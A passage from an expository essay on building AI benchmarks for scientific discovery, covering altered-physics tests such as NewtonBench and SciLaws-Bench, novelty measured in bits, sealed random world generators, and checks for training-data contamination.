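Worlds further down the table require the subject to give up more of its assumptions about the world. A new constant changes only one number, whereas a subject investigating the threads can't even begin by asking where the threads are. Some worlds in *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) contain hidden entities, such as invisible particles that behave like dark matter, and others have forces that vary over time. A law can change over time and still satisfy the rule that a world's laws must stay fixed, as long as the pattern of change is fixed. For example, the subject can discover that a pull reverses every ten seconds if it does so throughout the test.

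DARPA's SAIL-ON programme, which tested how agents cope with unexpected changes, classified novelty differently. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) lists the programme's eight levels. Three concern single entities: objects, agents (entities with a will of their own) and actions. Two concern several entities at once: relations (static) and interactions (dynamic). The other three are rules that constrain everything, the goals of outside agents, and events that no agent directly causes. At each level, the novelty may be a new class, a new attribute or a new representation.

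This hierarchy sorts novelties by the part of the world that changes, while the ladder sorts them by how much the subject has to rethink. Novelties at the same level of the hierarchy can therefore be on different rungs of the ladder. In Monopoly, a higher rent and a new kind of property both belong to the level of objects, but the rent is only a new constant. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' Monopoly agent coped far better with hard changes to attributes such as rent than with hard new kinds of object or action. SAIL-ON's hierarchy is still useful as a checklist, because a designer who thinks only of physics may forget that a world can also contain creatures with goals.

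### Where NewtonBench stands

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025), the best-known test built from changed laws of physics, is mostly on the second step of the ladder, a new formula. It starts with 12 real laws, one from each of 12 areas of physics, and changes the operators or exponents in their formulas. One or two changes make an easy law, one or two more make a medium law, and another one or two make a hard one. Three such series for each real law give 12 × 3 × 3 = 108 altered laws. In one gravity series, the force is first proportional to m₁m₂/r^1.5, then to (m₁m₂)²/r^1.5, and finally to (m₁ + m₂)²/r^1.5. The units of the constant change each time to keep the equation dimensionally consistent.

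Each of the 108 laws appears in three settings, which makes 324 tasks. In the simplest setting, the subject chooses the masses and the distance and measures the force. In the other two, which Zheng and colleagues call simple and complex systems, it observes only a consequence of the law. To study the speed of sound, for instance, it sends a pulse towards a wall and measures how long the echo takes. It can work out the speed because it knows that this time is twice the distance divided by the speed. It still has to find how the speed depends on the gas. The subject has up to ten rounds of experiments, with at most 20 measurements in each.

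Later papers disagree about what kind of novelty NewtonBench has. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes it as modifying known laws while keeping their dimensions consistent, and *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) calls the laws "counterfactually modified". Both descriptions match the original paper. Wiemann and colleagues instead write that NewtonBench shifts the parameters of known laws and preserves their "functional family", which would put it close to the first step. That is a fair description of replacing r² with r^1.5, if the exponent counts as a parameter, but it is wrong for many of the harder laws. For example, Hooke's law for springs, F = kx, eventually becomes F = 2(k + sin(x²)), which no choice of parameters in the original could produce.

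NewtonBench never fully reaches the third step because Zheng and colleagues did not allow new variables, though a few of its laws drop one. In one case, the force of gravity depends on only one of the two masses. NewtonBench also doesn't test the first step, because it accepts a submitted formula as correct whatever values its constants have.

Zheng and colleagues tested 11 models. The strongest, GPT-5, found the right formula in 75.9% of tasks when it had no tool for running code. Its results also show that a test's place on the ladder does not determine how hard the test is.

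| GPT-5's success rate | Law observed directly | Law inside a complex system |
|---|---|---|
| Easy laws | 90.3% | 72.9% |
| Hard laws | 87.5% | 40.3% |

On NewtonBench, GPT-5's score fell by only about three points when the formula was stranger but the law could still be observed directly. It fell by 17 points when an easy law was placed inside a complex system, and by 50 when the two difficulties were combined. Measurement noise of just 0.0001 also reduced GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 13–15%. A low score may therefore reflect trouble working backwards from indirect evidence, which would be equally hard with an ordinary law, rather than reliance on familiar physics.

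### Altered worlds and unrelated worlds

NewtonBench consists of *altered worlds*, whose laws are changed versions of real ones, so prior knowledge misleads subjects. An *unrelated world* has objects and laws with no real counterpart, so subjects have no prior knowledge of particular facts about it. The particle screen that Mynatt, Doherty and Tweney built for their students is close to an unrelated world, since nobody already has a belief about whether dark triangles stop particles.

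Altered worlds test whether a subject can give up a wrong expectation when the evidence contradicts it. Johannes Kepler had to do this when he abandoned circular orbits because a circle missed the observed positions of Mars by eight arcminutes, about a quarter of the width of the full moon. Unrelated worlds test whether a subject can make discoveries with no specific expectation to start from, roughly as the first people to study electricity had to. A subject could be good at one and bad at the other, so designers should not average the two scores.

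Failure in an altered world is also harder to interpret. A physics student who measures gravity and gets an exponent of 1.5 should suspect the equipment, because centuries of evidence support 2. A subject that reasons the same way is being sensible, unless it knows that the laws may differ from real ones. The tester should therefore tell the subject this at the start, but the warning can lead it to report changes that don't exist. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) describes a set of worlds that can reveal these false alarms. One of its 15 basic scenes is a room with ordinary physics, three balls, and a grey tile that does nothing. Each of the others changes a single law. *SciGame* (2026) also covers real and counterfactual worlds.

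Prior knowledge can both help and mislead a subject in an altered world. Someone who knows the real law of gravity will guess that masses and distance matter, and that the force weakens with distance. In many of NewtonBench's gravity worlds this is right, and the subject needs only to correct an exponent or an operator. Designers could test whether prior knowledge helps more than it misleads by using the same formula twice, once with the names "mass" and "distance" and once with meaningless labels. If the subject does better with the meaningless labels, its prior knowledge misled it more than it helped.

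However, meaningless labels don't make a world completely unrelated to what the subject already knows. A subject that sees one quantity shrink as another grows will probably try an inverse square early, because that form is common in physics. Designers can remove the subject's expectations about the particular law being tested. General habits, such as trying simple formulas first, belong on the list of things the subject may bring.

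### Three parallel physics worlds

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) shows how strongly familiar physics can influence language models. The test uses three worlds. In one, force equals mass times velocity (F = mv) instead of mass times acceleration. Another follows Aristotle's mechanics, in which, for example, a thing keeps moving only while something pushes it. The third, Decay World, has invented laws in four areas of physics.

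The subject receives 10 to 12 observations in everyday language, without modern physics terms, and does no experiments. It works through four stages. It infers rules from the observations, restates them precisely enough for someone else to use, predicts what will happen in new situations, and reviews its own work for mistakes. Each stage runs in a fresh session, and only the text of the earlier answers carries over. A run passes only if the first three stages succeed.

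Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together passed 6 of 15 runs in the F = mv world, 6 of 15 in Aristotle's, and none of 15 in Decay World. The criteria for Decay World were looser, because Zhang judged the content of the answers there but not their structure. The models almost never got the direction of a change wrong in Decay World, but they often got its size wrong because they went back to using real physics when they calculated.

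The F = mv world shows how that can happen. Suppose somebody pushes a cart with constant force for twice as long as before. In this world force fixes velocity, so the cart goes twice as far. Under Newton's law it would keep speeding up from rest and go four times as far. A subject that answers "four times" is right that the cart goes further, but gives the distance it would go under Newton's law. Testers who asked only whether the cart would go further could not detect the error.

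Decay World may not be harder because its laws are stranger, since it also covers four areas of physics, which leaves more room for mistakes. A subject with a 40% chance of getting each area right, independently of the others, would get all four right only 2.6% of the time and would most likely pass none of 15 runs. The other two worlds are not wholly new to the models. Aristotle's mechanics is in many books, and F = mv resembles what happens when someone pushes an object through honey. The models still failed 18 of 30 runs in these two worlds.

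The judging adds some uncertainty. A Claude model and a GPT model assessed every stage, and a person decided when they disagreed by more than 25%. A judge that shares the subject's tendency to revert to real physics may miss the same error, and if both judges missed it, no person would review the case. Zhang found that judges reliable in one world were not necessarily reliable in another. The subjects also missed their own errors. In runs that contained an earlier error, they wrongly reported none in their final review at least two-thirds of the time.

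### SciLaws-Bench and the familiar half of a law

In Zhang's worlds it is hard to tell how much of an answer came from memory. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* Their test, SciLaws-Bench, has 118 problems from six disciplines, each based on published research for which a formula and data exist. In one version, the subject receives the real data and tries to find a better formula than the published one. The other version uses worlds in which the published formula has been changed, for example by adding a term to a law for how strongly the ground shakes in an earthquake. AI agents proposed the changes, and a final judge chose one that was simple and physically plausible. The subject starts without data and queries a simulator that follows the changed formula.

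The judge is again a language model. It gives 0.5 for recovering the published formula, 0.75 for also finding most of the added terms, and 1 for the complete law. A subject that remembered every published formula and learned nothing from its experiments would therefore score 50%. GPT-6 scored 72.5%, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.7%, and GPT-5.5 scored 58.3%. Most of the other 11 models scored between 42% and 52%, so their averages alone don't show that they discovered anything.

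Huang and colleagues tested what the models remembered by giving them only a specification of the input and output variables and asking for the formula five times. They counted the formula as recalled if at least three answers matched. All fourteen models recalled the formula in 11 problems, some in 61, and none in 46. In the altered worlds, the models recovered the published part of the law in 92% of attempts at the 11 familiar problems and 61% of attempts at the 46 unfamiliar ones. They recovered the *complete* law in 12–13% of attempts, however familiar the published formula was. GPT-6 recovered the complete law in 42% of attempts overall and 39% of attempts at the unfamiliar problems.

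Memory thus helped the models recover the old part of a law but made little difference to whether they found the new part. This was clearest for the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a material absorbs light. All fourteen models recovered the familiar form, but none found what had changed. Anyone who scores altered worlds should therefore report separately how often the subject found the part that differs from reality. The 61% on unfamiliar problems is harder to interpret. The models may have worked out those formulas from the simulator's output, but they could also have remembered them with help from the test, which gave more scientific context than the memory check did.

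The same comparison gave a different result with real data. On average, a model beat the best published formula in 12% of the problems where every model knew that formula, and in 36% of those where none did. Knowing a formula may have discouraged the models from looking for a better one, or the famous formulas may be harder to improve.

### Measuring novelty in bits

"Familiar" and "unfamiliar" are rough categories, and information theory offers a finer measure. Let p be the probability that the subject gives the true law before any experiment. The novelty of the law, for that subject, is

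novelty = −log₂ p bits.

If p is 1/2, the novelty is 1 bit, and each halving of p adds another bit. For a subject that knows the 120 laws of the earlier generator and thinks them equally likely, p is 1/120 and the novelty is 6.9 bits. This agrees with the earlier result that seven experiments with two outcomes each could be enough.

The measure also quantifies the effect of a wrong expectation. If an unrelated world could follow any of 1,000 laws and the subject considers them equally likely, the novelty is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. In an altered world, the subject might give 95% of its confidence to the real law and spread the remaining 5% evenly over 1,000 altered ones. Then p is 0.05/1,000, and the novelty is 14.3 bits. The extra 4.3 bits are the evidence the subject needs to overcome its belief in the real law.

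By Bayes' rule, those bits must come from experiments whose results the subject could not already foresee. If the true law predicts the results with certainty, then an ideal reasoner's confidence in that law after seeing them is p/P(results), where P(results) is the probability the reasoner gave those results beforehand. Confidence reaches 1 only when P(results) has fallen to p, so the results must together be as improbable beforehand as the law itself. Wason's students learned so little from testing 8, 10, 12 because they could already foresee the result.

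For p to have a definite value, the designers must first decide which answers count as correct. If a constant had to be exact, nobody could guess it, and its novelty would be infinite. If the constant lies between 1 and 100 and the grader accepts anything within 1%, there are about 230 distinguishable values. If the subject thinks each is equally likely, finding the constant adds nearly 8 bits.

Even with that settled, nobody can read p directly from a language model. The model assigns probabilities to pieces of text, and the same law can appear as many different texts, because a formula can be rearranged, put into words or written as code. Modern models also reason at length before they answer, so p is a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to the law. Many developers don't reveal the probabilities. And a model might always answer with the law it ranks first, even if it ranks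 the true law second and would try it as soon as the first one failed. The frequency of its answers would then make the true law look newer than it is.

Testers can approximate p by asking the subject for the law many times before any experiment and counting the correct answers. This works well for familiar laws but badly for new ones. If none of 300 independent answers is correct, the tester can be about 95% confident that p is below 1%, which means a novelty of at least 6.6 bits. Showing 20 bits of novelty this way would take about three million answers. An easier check is to ask for a ranked list of 100 candidate laws, which would also reveal the true law if the subject ranked it second.

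Huang and colleagues' memory check is a crude version of this count. It treats a formula that a model gives in two answers out of five as not recalled, although the formula's novelty is only 1.3 bits, compared with about 0.7 bits for one given in three out of five. Some of the 46 "unfamiliar" formulas may therefore be quite familiar. The check also tests recall of the published formula, not the altered one. The altered law could be easier to guess than it seems, because the designers chose simple, plausible changes, which a subject would naturally try first.

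With a generator, designers can set a lower bound on novelty without needing answers from the subject. If the generator draws each law from N equally likely possibilities, the novelty averaged over many draws is at least log₂ N bits, even for a subject that knows the whole range, as long as nothing about the particular draw has leaked. The average is usually higher for a subject that does not know the range. But the number of bits does not indicate what kind of discovery the subject has to make. A constant with 20 random digits carries 66 bits and is still on the lowest step of the ladder, so designers need to state both the step and the bits.

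A fixed set of published laws has no such lasting minimum. Zheng and colleagues printed all 108 of NewtonBench's altered laws in their paper. A later model that had memorised them and recognised a gravity world would need only 3.2 bits of information to pick the right formula from nine.

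## Building a world that its own testers do not know

A printed set of laws soon stops being new, so testers need a way to make fresh worlds. If people make them by hand, those people know the laws. To keep a world secret even from the testers, the designers should leave every step that would reveal the law to a program. The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. The designers define a range of possible laws.
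2. They write a simulator, which calculates what happens in the world, and the instruments through which the subject acts and measures.
3. A program gives everything in the world a meaningless name.
4. The program draws a world at random from the range.
5. It checks that the world is solvable, not trivial and unlike known laws, and draws again if the world fails.
6. The designers seal the draw by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of it.
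7. After the test they reveal the draw, so that anyone can check it against the fingerprint.

### An invented example with 512 laws

Here is a small invented world to try the procedure on. It is a box with two dials, a switch and a display. The dials, a and b, can take any value from 1 to 10, and the switch, d, is on or off. The display shows

y = c · [f(a) ∘ g(b)]

The functions f and g each have one of eight shapes: x, x², x³, √x, 1/x, 2ˣ, ln x or sin x. The operation ∘ is either addition or multiplication. The factor c is 1 while the switch is off. When the switch is on, c becomes −1 under one of four rules: always, only if a > b, only if b > 5, or only if a + b > 10.

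That makes 8 × 8 × 2 × 4 = 512 possible laws, or 9 bits of novelty for a subject that knows the range. One draw might give y = √a × ln b, where the sign flips when the switch is on and b is above 5.

A subject that doesn't know the range has to work much like a scientist with an unfamiliar device. It might leave the switch off, hold b fixed and turn a through several values to trace a curve, then repeat this with a different b. If the world adds f and g, the new curve is the old one shifted up or down by a fixed amount. If it multiplies them, every point changes by the same factor. The subject can trace the effect of b in the same way. Then it turns the switch on, finds that the sign changes at some settings and not at others, and has to work out why. All this might take 30 or 40 readings.

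### Instruments and names

The simulator for this box is a single formula plus some measurement noise. A richer world needs more, but the designers can still keep the law separate from the rest of the program, so that the generator can insert any law without anyone rewriting the code. Wiemann and colleagues did this in DiscoverPhysics. Each particle in their simulator has one number for how strongly it acts on others and another for how strongly it responds to them, and the force between two particles can be any function of these numbers, the distance and the time. The subject chooses where to place particles, how fast they start and when to measure them, and the simulator returns their positions and velocities.

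Instruments also limit what a subject can discover. If the display showed only whole numbers, sin a + b and 1/a + b would both appear as 7 when a is 3 and b is 7, although their values are 7.14 and 7.33. Instruments can also reveal too much. The dials start at 1 because, if the subject could turn b to zero, the display for a world containing 1/b might show "division by zero", which would give away the shape of g in one reading.

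The program then names the parts. The dials might become "velm" and "tark", and the switch "osp". It should draw the names independently of the law and shuffle the order in which the instructions list the parts, so that a developer can't learn, say, that the first dial usually has the stronger effect. Meaningless names don't disguise the form of a law. If the display shows velm times tark, the world's law has the same form as Ohm's law, in which voltage is current times resistance.

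### Drawing and filtering without looking

A number called the *seed* determines all the program's random choices, so anyone who has the seed and the program can recreate the world exactly.

Some draws will be unsuitable, and the program has to find these by itself. To check that a world is solvable, it can run a solver that has a list of all 512 laws but only the subject's instruments and the same number of readings. The world passes if exactly one law fits the solver's measurements. This would catch, for example, a programming error that disconnected a dial. But passing proves only that the readings contain enough information to identify the law from the list. To judge whether a subject without the list could find the law, the designers must have people or AI systems try practice worlds from the same generator.

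A world is trivial if a crude method can predict it. For example, the program might take ten random readings for each position of the switch and fit a flat surface to each set. These surfaces would predict every reading in a world where y = a + b and the switch always flips the sign, so the program would reject that world.

To check that the law is unlike known ones, the program compares it with a library of real formulas. Many laws in physics multiply simple powers of two quantities. Five of the eight shapes are simple powers (x, x², x³, √x and 1/x), which gives 5 × 5 = 25 such products, or 100 laws with the four sign rules. If the program rejects them all, 412 laws remain, or 8.7 bits. Every filter reduces the number of possible laws, so designers should calculate a world's novelty after filtering.

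Language models can do more complicated checks. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* describes a system called LongChang in which one model designs a scene and its altered laws. Automated tests then check whether the simulator follows those laws, and another model reviews the program and the test results. If anything fails, the first model revises the scene. Nobody has to read the laws for this to work, although the authors recorded them and printed them in an appendix.

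LongChang also shows a danger of using a model as designer. GPT-6 Astra designed and reviewed three new scenes and was also the subject that explored them. It built all three around a mistake it had made, and later corrected, while exploring an earlier scene. Astra established the full law in a third of its runs in that scene and in two-thirds of its runs in another, but in none of its runs in the new scenes. Designing the scenes therefore doesn't appear to have helped it. The drop isn't good evidence of a limit on its ability either, because the scenes targeted a known weakness and the percentages suggest only three runs per scene.

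### Why a person should not do the filtering

Automatic filters miss things that a person would notice at once, so a person could look through the draws and pick the good ones. *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation* (Bercasio, Wong and Dannenhauer, 2023) describes how this works for games such as Monopoly. A generator produces at least 100 candidate rule changes. A software developer reads through the files, picks a promising change, writes it into the game, tests it on a baseline agent and revises it if it makes too little difference. Choosing a change takes about half an hour, and the whole process takes two to four hours.

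The developer who chose the new rule ends up knowing it at least as well as anyone, so they could no longer act as tester in a test of discovery. Choosing also narrows the range of possible worlds. If someone reads 100 candidates and keeps ten, that person and anyone who sees their notes know that each test world is one of ten, which leaves only 3.3 bits of uncertainty.

When a person chooses which worlds to keep, their taste also makes those worlds more alike. Bercasio and colleagues want to reduce the bias of human imagination, and a generator does suggest changes that a person might never think of. But they also expect developers to learn which kinds of change usually work, such as a new precondition for an event, and to look for those. Changes that people find interesting are probably also easier for a model trained on human writing to guess. An automatic filter can have a similar bias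 if it keeps the worlds where one particular agent fails.

The designers of a discovery test can still use human judgement by inspecting worlds that they will never use in the test. If they thoroughly examine 60 sample worlds and find no faults, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the generator's worlds are faulty. If they find a fault, they should repair the generator and draw a new sample, leaving the test worlds unopened. Bercasio and colleagues found such a fault. Their description of Monopoly included an extra turn that was missing from the simulated game, so the generator produced changes to a rule that did not exist.

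### Sealing the draw

Outsiders also need a reason to believe that the testers used the world they drew, because testers who disliked a result could quietly replace the world and run the test again.

A *cryptographic hash function* prevents this. It turns any number or file into a short string of characters called a hash (64 characters for the widely used SHA-256). Anyone can calculate the hash of a given number, but there is no practical way to work back from the hash to the number, or to find a different number with the same hash. Before the test, the designers publish the hashes of the seed and of the generator's code. Afterwards they publish the seed and the code. Anyone can then check both hashes and run the code to confirm that it produces the world the subject investigated.

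The seed has to be long. If it were a number between one and a million, a developer could hash every possible seed in about a second and see which one matched. A random seed of 256 binary digits has far too many possible values to check this way.

A published hash proves that nobody changed the seed later, but the designers could have drawn a hundred worlds and sealed the one that suited them. To rule this out, the designers can publish the hash of a secret number before the developer announces a second number. The program then combines the two numbers into the seed and draws worlds in a fixed order until one passes the filters. The designers cannot pick the world because they commit to their number before they learn the developer's, and the developer cannot work out the world without the designers' number.

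Hashing doesn't stop the designers from looking at the world once they have both numbers. They could have a computer generate the secret number and split it between two people from different organisations, so that neither can run the generator alone. This still requires trusting the computer and its records.

Revealing the code also makes the whole range public, so the designers should reveal it only when they retire the range. Until then, an independent auditor can check the code in private. No published test of discovery appears to have sealed its draws this way. In the Monopoly evaluation, Kejriwal and Thomas relied on secrecy and good faith.

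### What a leaked generator gives away

Sealing doesn't help if a developer gets hold of the generator, because the developer can list the possible laws without knowing the seed. Suppose the subject in the box world has the list of 512 laws. It leaves the switch off and sets a to 3 and b to 7. At this setting, each of the 128 formulas gives a different reading to three decimal places. The display shows 3.370, which only √a × ln b produces.

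The subject then turns the switch on and sets a to 4 and b to 2. The sign does not flip, which rules out "always" and "a > b" and leaves "b > 5" and "a + b > 10". Next, the subject sets a to 2 and b to 7, which satisfies "b > 5" but not "a + b > 10". The sign flips, so the rule is "b > 5".

The subject has found the law in three readings. Because of the leak, it only had to choose among 512 candidates. It did not have to trace a curve, ask whether the two effects add or multiply, or consider what the switch might do. If the test allows 40 readings and counts only correct laws, this subject gets the same score as one that worked everything out.

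A bigger range offers less protection than the number of laws suggests. With 1,000 shapes for f and 1,000 for g, there would be eight million laws, or about 23 bits. But a subject that knows the range can hold b still and identify f among 1,000 shapes, then do the same for g, so it never has to consider all eight million laws at once. This also limits Xu and Ren's asymmetry criterion, which says that working back from a world to its structure should be hard. How hard it is depends on how much the investigator already knows about the generator. A range protects the test best when the developer doesn't know what parts its laws have.

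### Three ways to build a world

Who knows a world's laws depends on how designers build it. Instead of using a generator of this kind, they can write each world by hand, or set simple low-level rules and let more complicated regularities emerge from them.

| How the designers build the world | Who knows the law in use | How testers can score an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Experts write each world | The authors | Against a written answer, or by its predictions |
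| A generator draws each world | Nobody until the reveal, if the draw stays sealed; the designers know the range | Against an answer that the program writes, or by its predictions |
| Designers set low-level rules only | The designers know the rules, but at first nobody knows the regularities | By its predictions |

Most published tests hide the laws from the subject but not from the testers. Zheng and colleagues printed every law in NewtonBench. For SciLaws-Bench, Huang and colleagues had people verify the material that AI agents had helped to assemble. Wiemann and colleagues hide 11 of their 22 worlds from developers, but they describe the physics as "unusual but designed by us". Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency also tried out worlds with hidden rules "put in place by us" in *an ai scientist benchmark*. These tests can show that a subject found something it had not been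 told, but they can rule out help from a tester who knew the answer only where a program handles every exchange with the subject.

An expert writing worlds by hand can invent a conceptual surprise, such as an extra dimension of space, which a generator will never produce unless somebody has put it in the range. But Wiemann and colleagues found that, although their simulator accepts any force law, each new world takes human effort because somebody has to think of an interesting law and write a marking scheme for explanations of it. A generator can write a simple marking scheme itself. In the box world, the scheme could give one mark each for the shape of f, the shape of g, the operation and the sign rule.

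The best-known example of emergent regularities is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised and Martin Gardner made famous in 1970. It takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a living cell survives if it has two or three living neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. Conway knew these rules but not whether any starting pattern could grow forever. He guessed that none could and offered $50 for a proof either way. Within weeks, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led by Bill Gosper found a pattern that grows forever by repeatedly sending out small moving shapes.

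In a test built like this, the designers could not give away the regularities, because they would not know them, at least until they began to study the world themselves. Testers could still score predictions by running the simulator from a new starting point and comparing the result with the subject's prediction, but they would have no answer key for checking a stated regularity. The designers would also struggle to filter out unsuitable worlds, since many sets of simple rules produce only stillness or noise. And a subject that worked out the low-level rules could predict everything by simulating them, without noticing any of the regularities.

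### Alien Biology

*Alien Biology* (Dan Oblinger, 2025) makes the most ambitious proposal for a generator. Oblinger wants to test whether an AI system can investigate a living system that has the complexity of real biology but none of its particular facts. He would first encode thousands of real biological processes in a common format, along with typical tasks such as diagnosing an illness. He would then train a generative model on these to learn which kinds of process are plausible and how they connect. This model would produce new organisms, another would name their parts, and the subject would have to understand and control the organisms.

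In this format, a world is a tree of nested parts. One example has 15,000 single-celled organisms, each with 65 organelles that supply energy, floating among 300,000 particles of food. Processes convert one molecule into another or move molecules from one part to another. The subject can measure properties, such as the concentration of a molecule, and act on the world, for instance by heating a part for a certain time. It might have to predict who will fall ill, find a cure or design a new organism. The designers could vary one kind of difficulty at a time, for instance by adding levels between molecule and organism.

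Oblinger claims that testing of this kind is "guaranteed free from contamination by training data". His main argument is that the generator has far fewer parameters than it would need to store the facts of Earth's biology, so it has to compress them into general patterns. In his example, the generator might learn that metabolism often involves cycles, but lose the particular molecules and enzymes of the Krebs cycle, the ring of eight reactions through which cells get energy from food.

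The argument shows that the generator can't store all of biology, but it could still store some of it. Specifying a cycle of eight molecules from a catalogue of 1,000 takes about 80 bits. A very small generator, with 10,000 parameters of 16 bits each, holds 160,000 bits, enough for 2,000 such cycles. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found in 2022 that language models are more likely to reproduce a passage word for word if it occurs many times in their training data. A generator trained on biology could likewise keep the most common pathways, which the subject is most likely to know, and lose the rare ones. A better safeguard than compression would be to compare each new pathway with the real ones in the training set and reject close matches.

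Even a perfect generator of this kind would preserve general patterns, because Oblinger wants it to retain feedback loops, mechanisms that keep conditions stable, and organisation in levels. A subject that has read biology textbooks already knows these patterns. Suppose a generated pathway has five molecules and five enzymes, and one of the molecules blocks one of the enzymes. There are 25 possibilities, so the answer has 4.6 bits of novelty for a subject with no expectations. In real cells, the final product of a pathway often blocks the first enzyme. If this were true of 80% of generated pathways, a subject that expected it would face only 0.3 bits of novelty in those pathways, and could answer correctly 80% of the time without an experiment.

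Oblinger anticipates part of this objection. He assumes that the subject has learned from its training how biologists reason, and says that the test measures how far it can apply those methods as the system grows more complex. He compares this with multiplication, where someone can know the method and still make mistakes with ten-digit numbers. This is reasonable to measure, but he also concludes that strong performance could not come from matching patterns in the training data. That doesn't follow, because a subject that expects the final product to block the first enzyme is matching such a pattern. His design probably removes most particular facts. To remove the structural hints too, a designer could place the feedback at random in half of the worlds and see whether subjects do worse there.

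For the names of parts, Oblinger suggests learning from real biology how names relate to functions, then generating new names that may or may not fit each part's function. Names that fit are hints. For instance, a molecule whose name ends in "-ase" will look like an enzyme to anyone who has studied biology. According to the project's website (Oblinger, 2025), the software can also replace all names with opaque ones, which is safer for a test of discovery.

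Much of the software exists. It can simulate networks of reactions, create diseases and set diagnostic tasks. It also includes three baselines: an "oracle" (normally a reference that has access to the right answer), an agent that acts at random, and a zero baseline. These would help filter worlds automatically, because a world where even the oracle scores badly is probably faulty, and one where random actions score well is too easy. But neither the proposal nor the website reports a score for any AI model, so Oblinger's prediction that current systems will fail to build one layer of concepts on another remains untested.

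Anyone can download the code by following the *Alien Biology* documentation. This makes the simulator easier to check, but it also gives developers unlimited practice worlds, so an official test would need a private range of worlds. Unlimited worlds only stop a model from memorising a fixed set of answers, although Oblinger's website presents them as a protection against overfitting.

A later research plan, *Experiments in AI Alignment*, relies partly on emergent regularities. Its worlds contain only chemistry, from which all relationships between species are supposed to emerge. But the plan lists "we know ground truth" as an advantage, and in one experiment the designers make two species depend on each other, for example by having one produce a molecule that the other needs. The subject must discover this dependence before it harms either species. The designers therefore know the most important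 regularity in advance, even if others emerge that they did not foresee.

### Numberwang

Another project, by eggsyntax and ncase, started with a much simpler test, which they planned to replace with randomly drawn worlds. In *Numberwang* (January 2025), they reported a pilot based on Peter Wason's number game. They generated 60 rules about lists of whole numbers and drew ten at random, spread across levels of difficulty. One rule was that a list must contain an odd number of odd numbers. For each rule, each of 11 language models received three lists that obeyed it. The model could then propose five lists per round, for up to 19 rounds, and learn which of them obeyed the rule.

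The models found 11% of the rules on average. Claude 3.6 Sonnet found four of the ten, OpenAI's o1-preview found three, and no other model found more than one. These models are long out of date, so the scores are of historical interest only. The scores understate what the models could do, because in about a quarter of cases a model failed to produce output in the required format. The authors had refined their instructions mainly with Sonnet, which may have given it an advantage.

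In one of its failures, o1-preview made a mistake like those Wason's subjects made. The rule was that the number of items in the list must be prime. In the model's tests, lists with one item failed and lists with two or three passed, so it concluded that any list of at least two whole numbers was acceptable. It never tried a list of four, which would have disproved this.

The pilot did not exclude prior knowledge, as *Numberwang* acknowledges. One rule was a variant of the hailstone sequence, a well-known puzzle in which you halve a number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add one. The variant multiplied by five instead of three. It was easier than the authors had expected, and they suspected that the models had read many descriptions of the original. The testers also knew the rules, and so did Claude 3.6 Sonnet in its other role of checking the lists and judging the final answers.

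The full experiment would have solved several of these problems. A program would invent a small world with its own object types, properties, operations and causal laws, all randomly named. For example, a "zorple" has a "zibblosity", which doubles when somebody "splorficates" the zorple. An automated laboratory assistant would run the experiments the subject requested and report the results, without taking any initiative. One of the authors said in the comments that they would try to avoid worlds with the same structure as real systems, which would also have dealt with the Ohm's law problem. If nobody had looked at the draws, the procedure would have been very close to the one at the start of this section, apart from the seal.

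The authors expected the project to run until April 2025. In August 2026 their post still described the full experiment as "in progress", and they do not appear to have published any results. The author who replied to comments had no particular plans to release an official benchmark, was wary of publishing anything that might help make AI systems more capable, and intended to work on other questions afterwards. It is unknown whether any of this explains the lack of published results.

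## Checking that the subject did not already have the knowledge

Even a newly invented rule can be partly familiar to the subject, as Numberwang's variant of the hailstone sequence suggests. Testers therefore need evidence about the subject as well as the world. They can compare dates, search the training text, look for statistical signs of memory, remove revealing names, or have the subject answer without doing experiments. The later checks in this list are generally stronger, but each can miss knowledge that another would detect.

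### Dates

The weakest check compares the age of a law with the subject's *knowledge cutoff*, the date when its training text ends, according to the developer. *SciGame*, which tests models on real laws and altered versions of them, relies on this check for 24 recent laws. The laws come from 23 journal papers published between 30 April and 15 September 2026, whose first preprints also had to appear after the cutoff. Of the nine models tested, GPT-6 Astra has the latest cutoff, 30 April.

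Only the developer knows whether a cutoff is accurate. DeepSeek-V4 Flash has a reported cutoff of July 2025 but came out a year later. Developers often train a model further between the cutoff and the release, sometimes on newer material. *SciGame* acknowledges that its filter reduces the problem but doesn't rule it out.

A law from a new paper may also have a familiar form. One of the 24 laws gives the temperature at which davemaoite, a mineral deep in the Earth, changes its crystal structure: T = 533 + 2.4P, where P is the pressure in gigapascals. The two numbers are new, but anyone might guess that the temperature changes linearly with pressure.

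Dates are more useful for an invented world. If the developer delivered the finished subject before the program drew the world's law, the subject can't have known that particular law in advance. But dates can't show that the range of possible laws stayed secret.

### Searching the training text

A few developers publish their training text, including the Allen Institute for AI, which does so for its OLMo models. In 2025 the institute released OLMoTrace, a tool that finds word-for-word matches between a model's answer and that text within seconds. A match shows that the subject could have learned the law there. The absence of a match is much weaker evidence that it didn't, because people can write the same law in many ways. For example, a search for "The force falls with the square of the distance" would not find F = Gm₁m₂/r². Searches for short formulas can also return irrelevant matches.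 One possible law of the box with two dials was y = √a × ln b, and a search for it would probably turn up calculus exercises unrelated to the test.

Searches work best on strings that should not exist anywhere else. No ordinary text contains "velm", "tark" and "osp" together, so if a search finds these names for the parts of the box, somebody has released part of the test. Designers can also plant such strings. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, has a long random code in its files. The code helps even when the training text is secret, because a tester can give a model the first half and ask for the rest. A model that completes the code has almost certainly trained on a text containing it. Failure proves little, since the developer may have deleted the code and kept the rest of the file.

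### Statistical signs of memory

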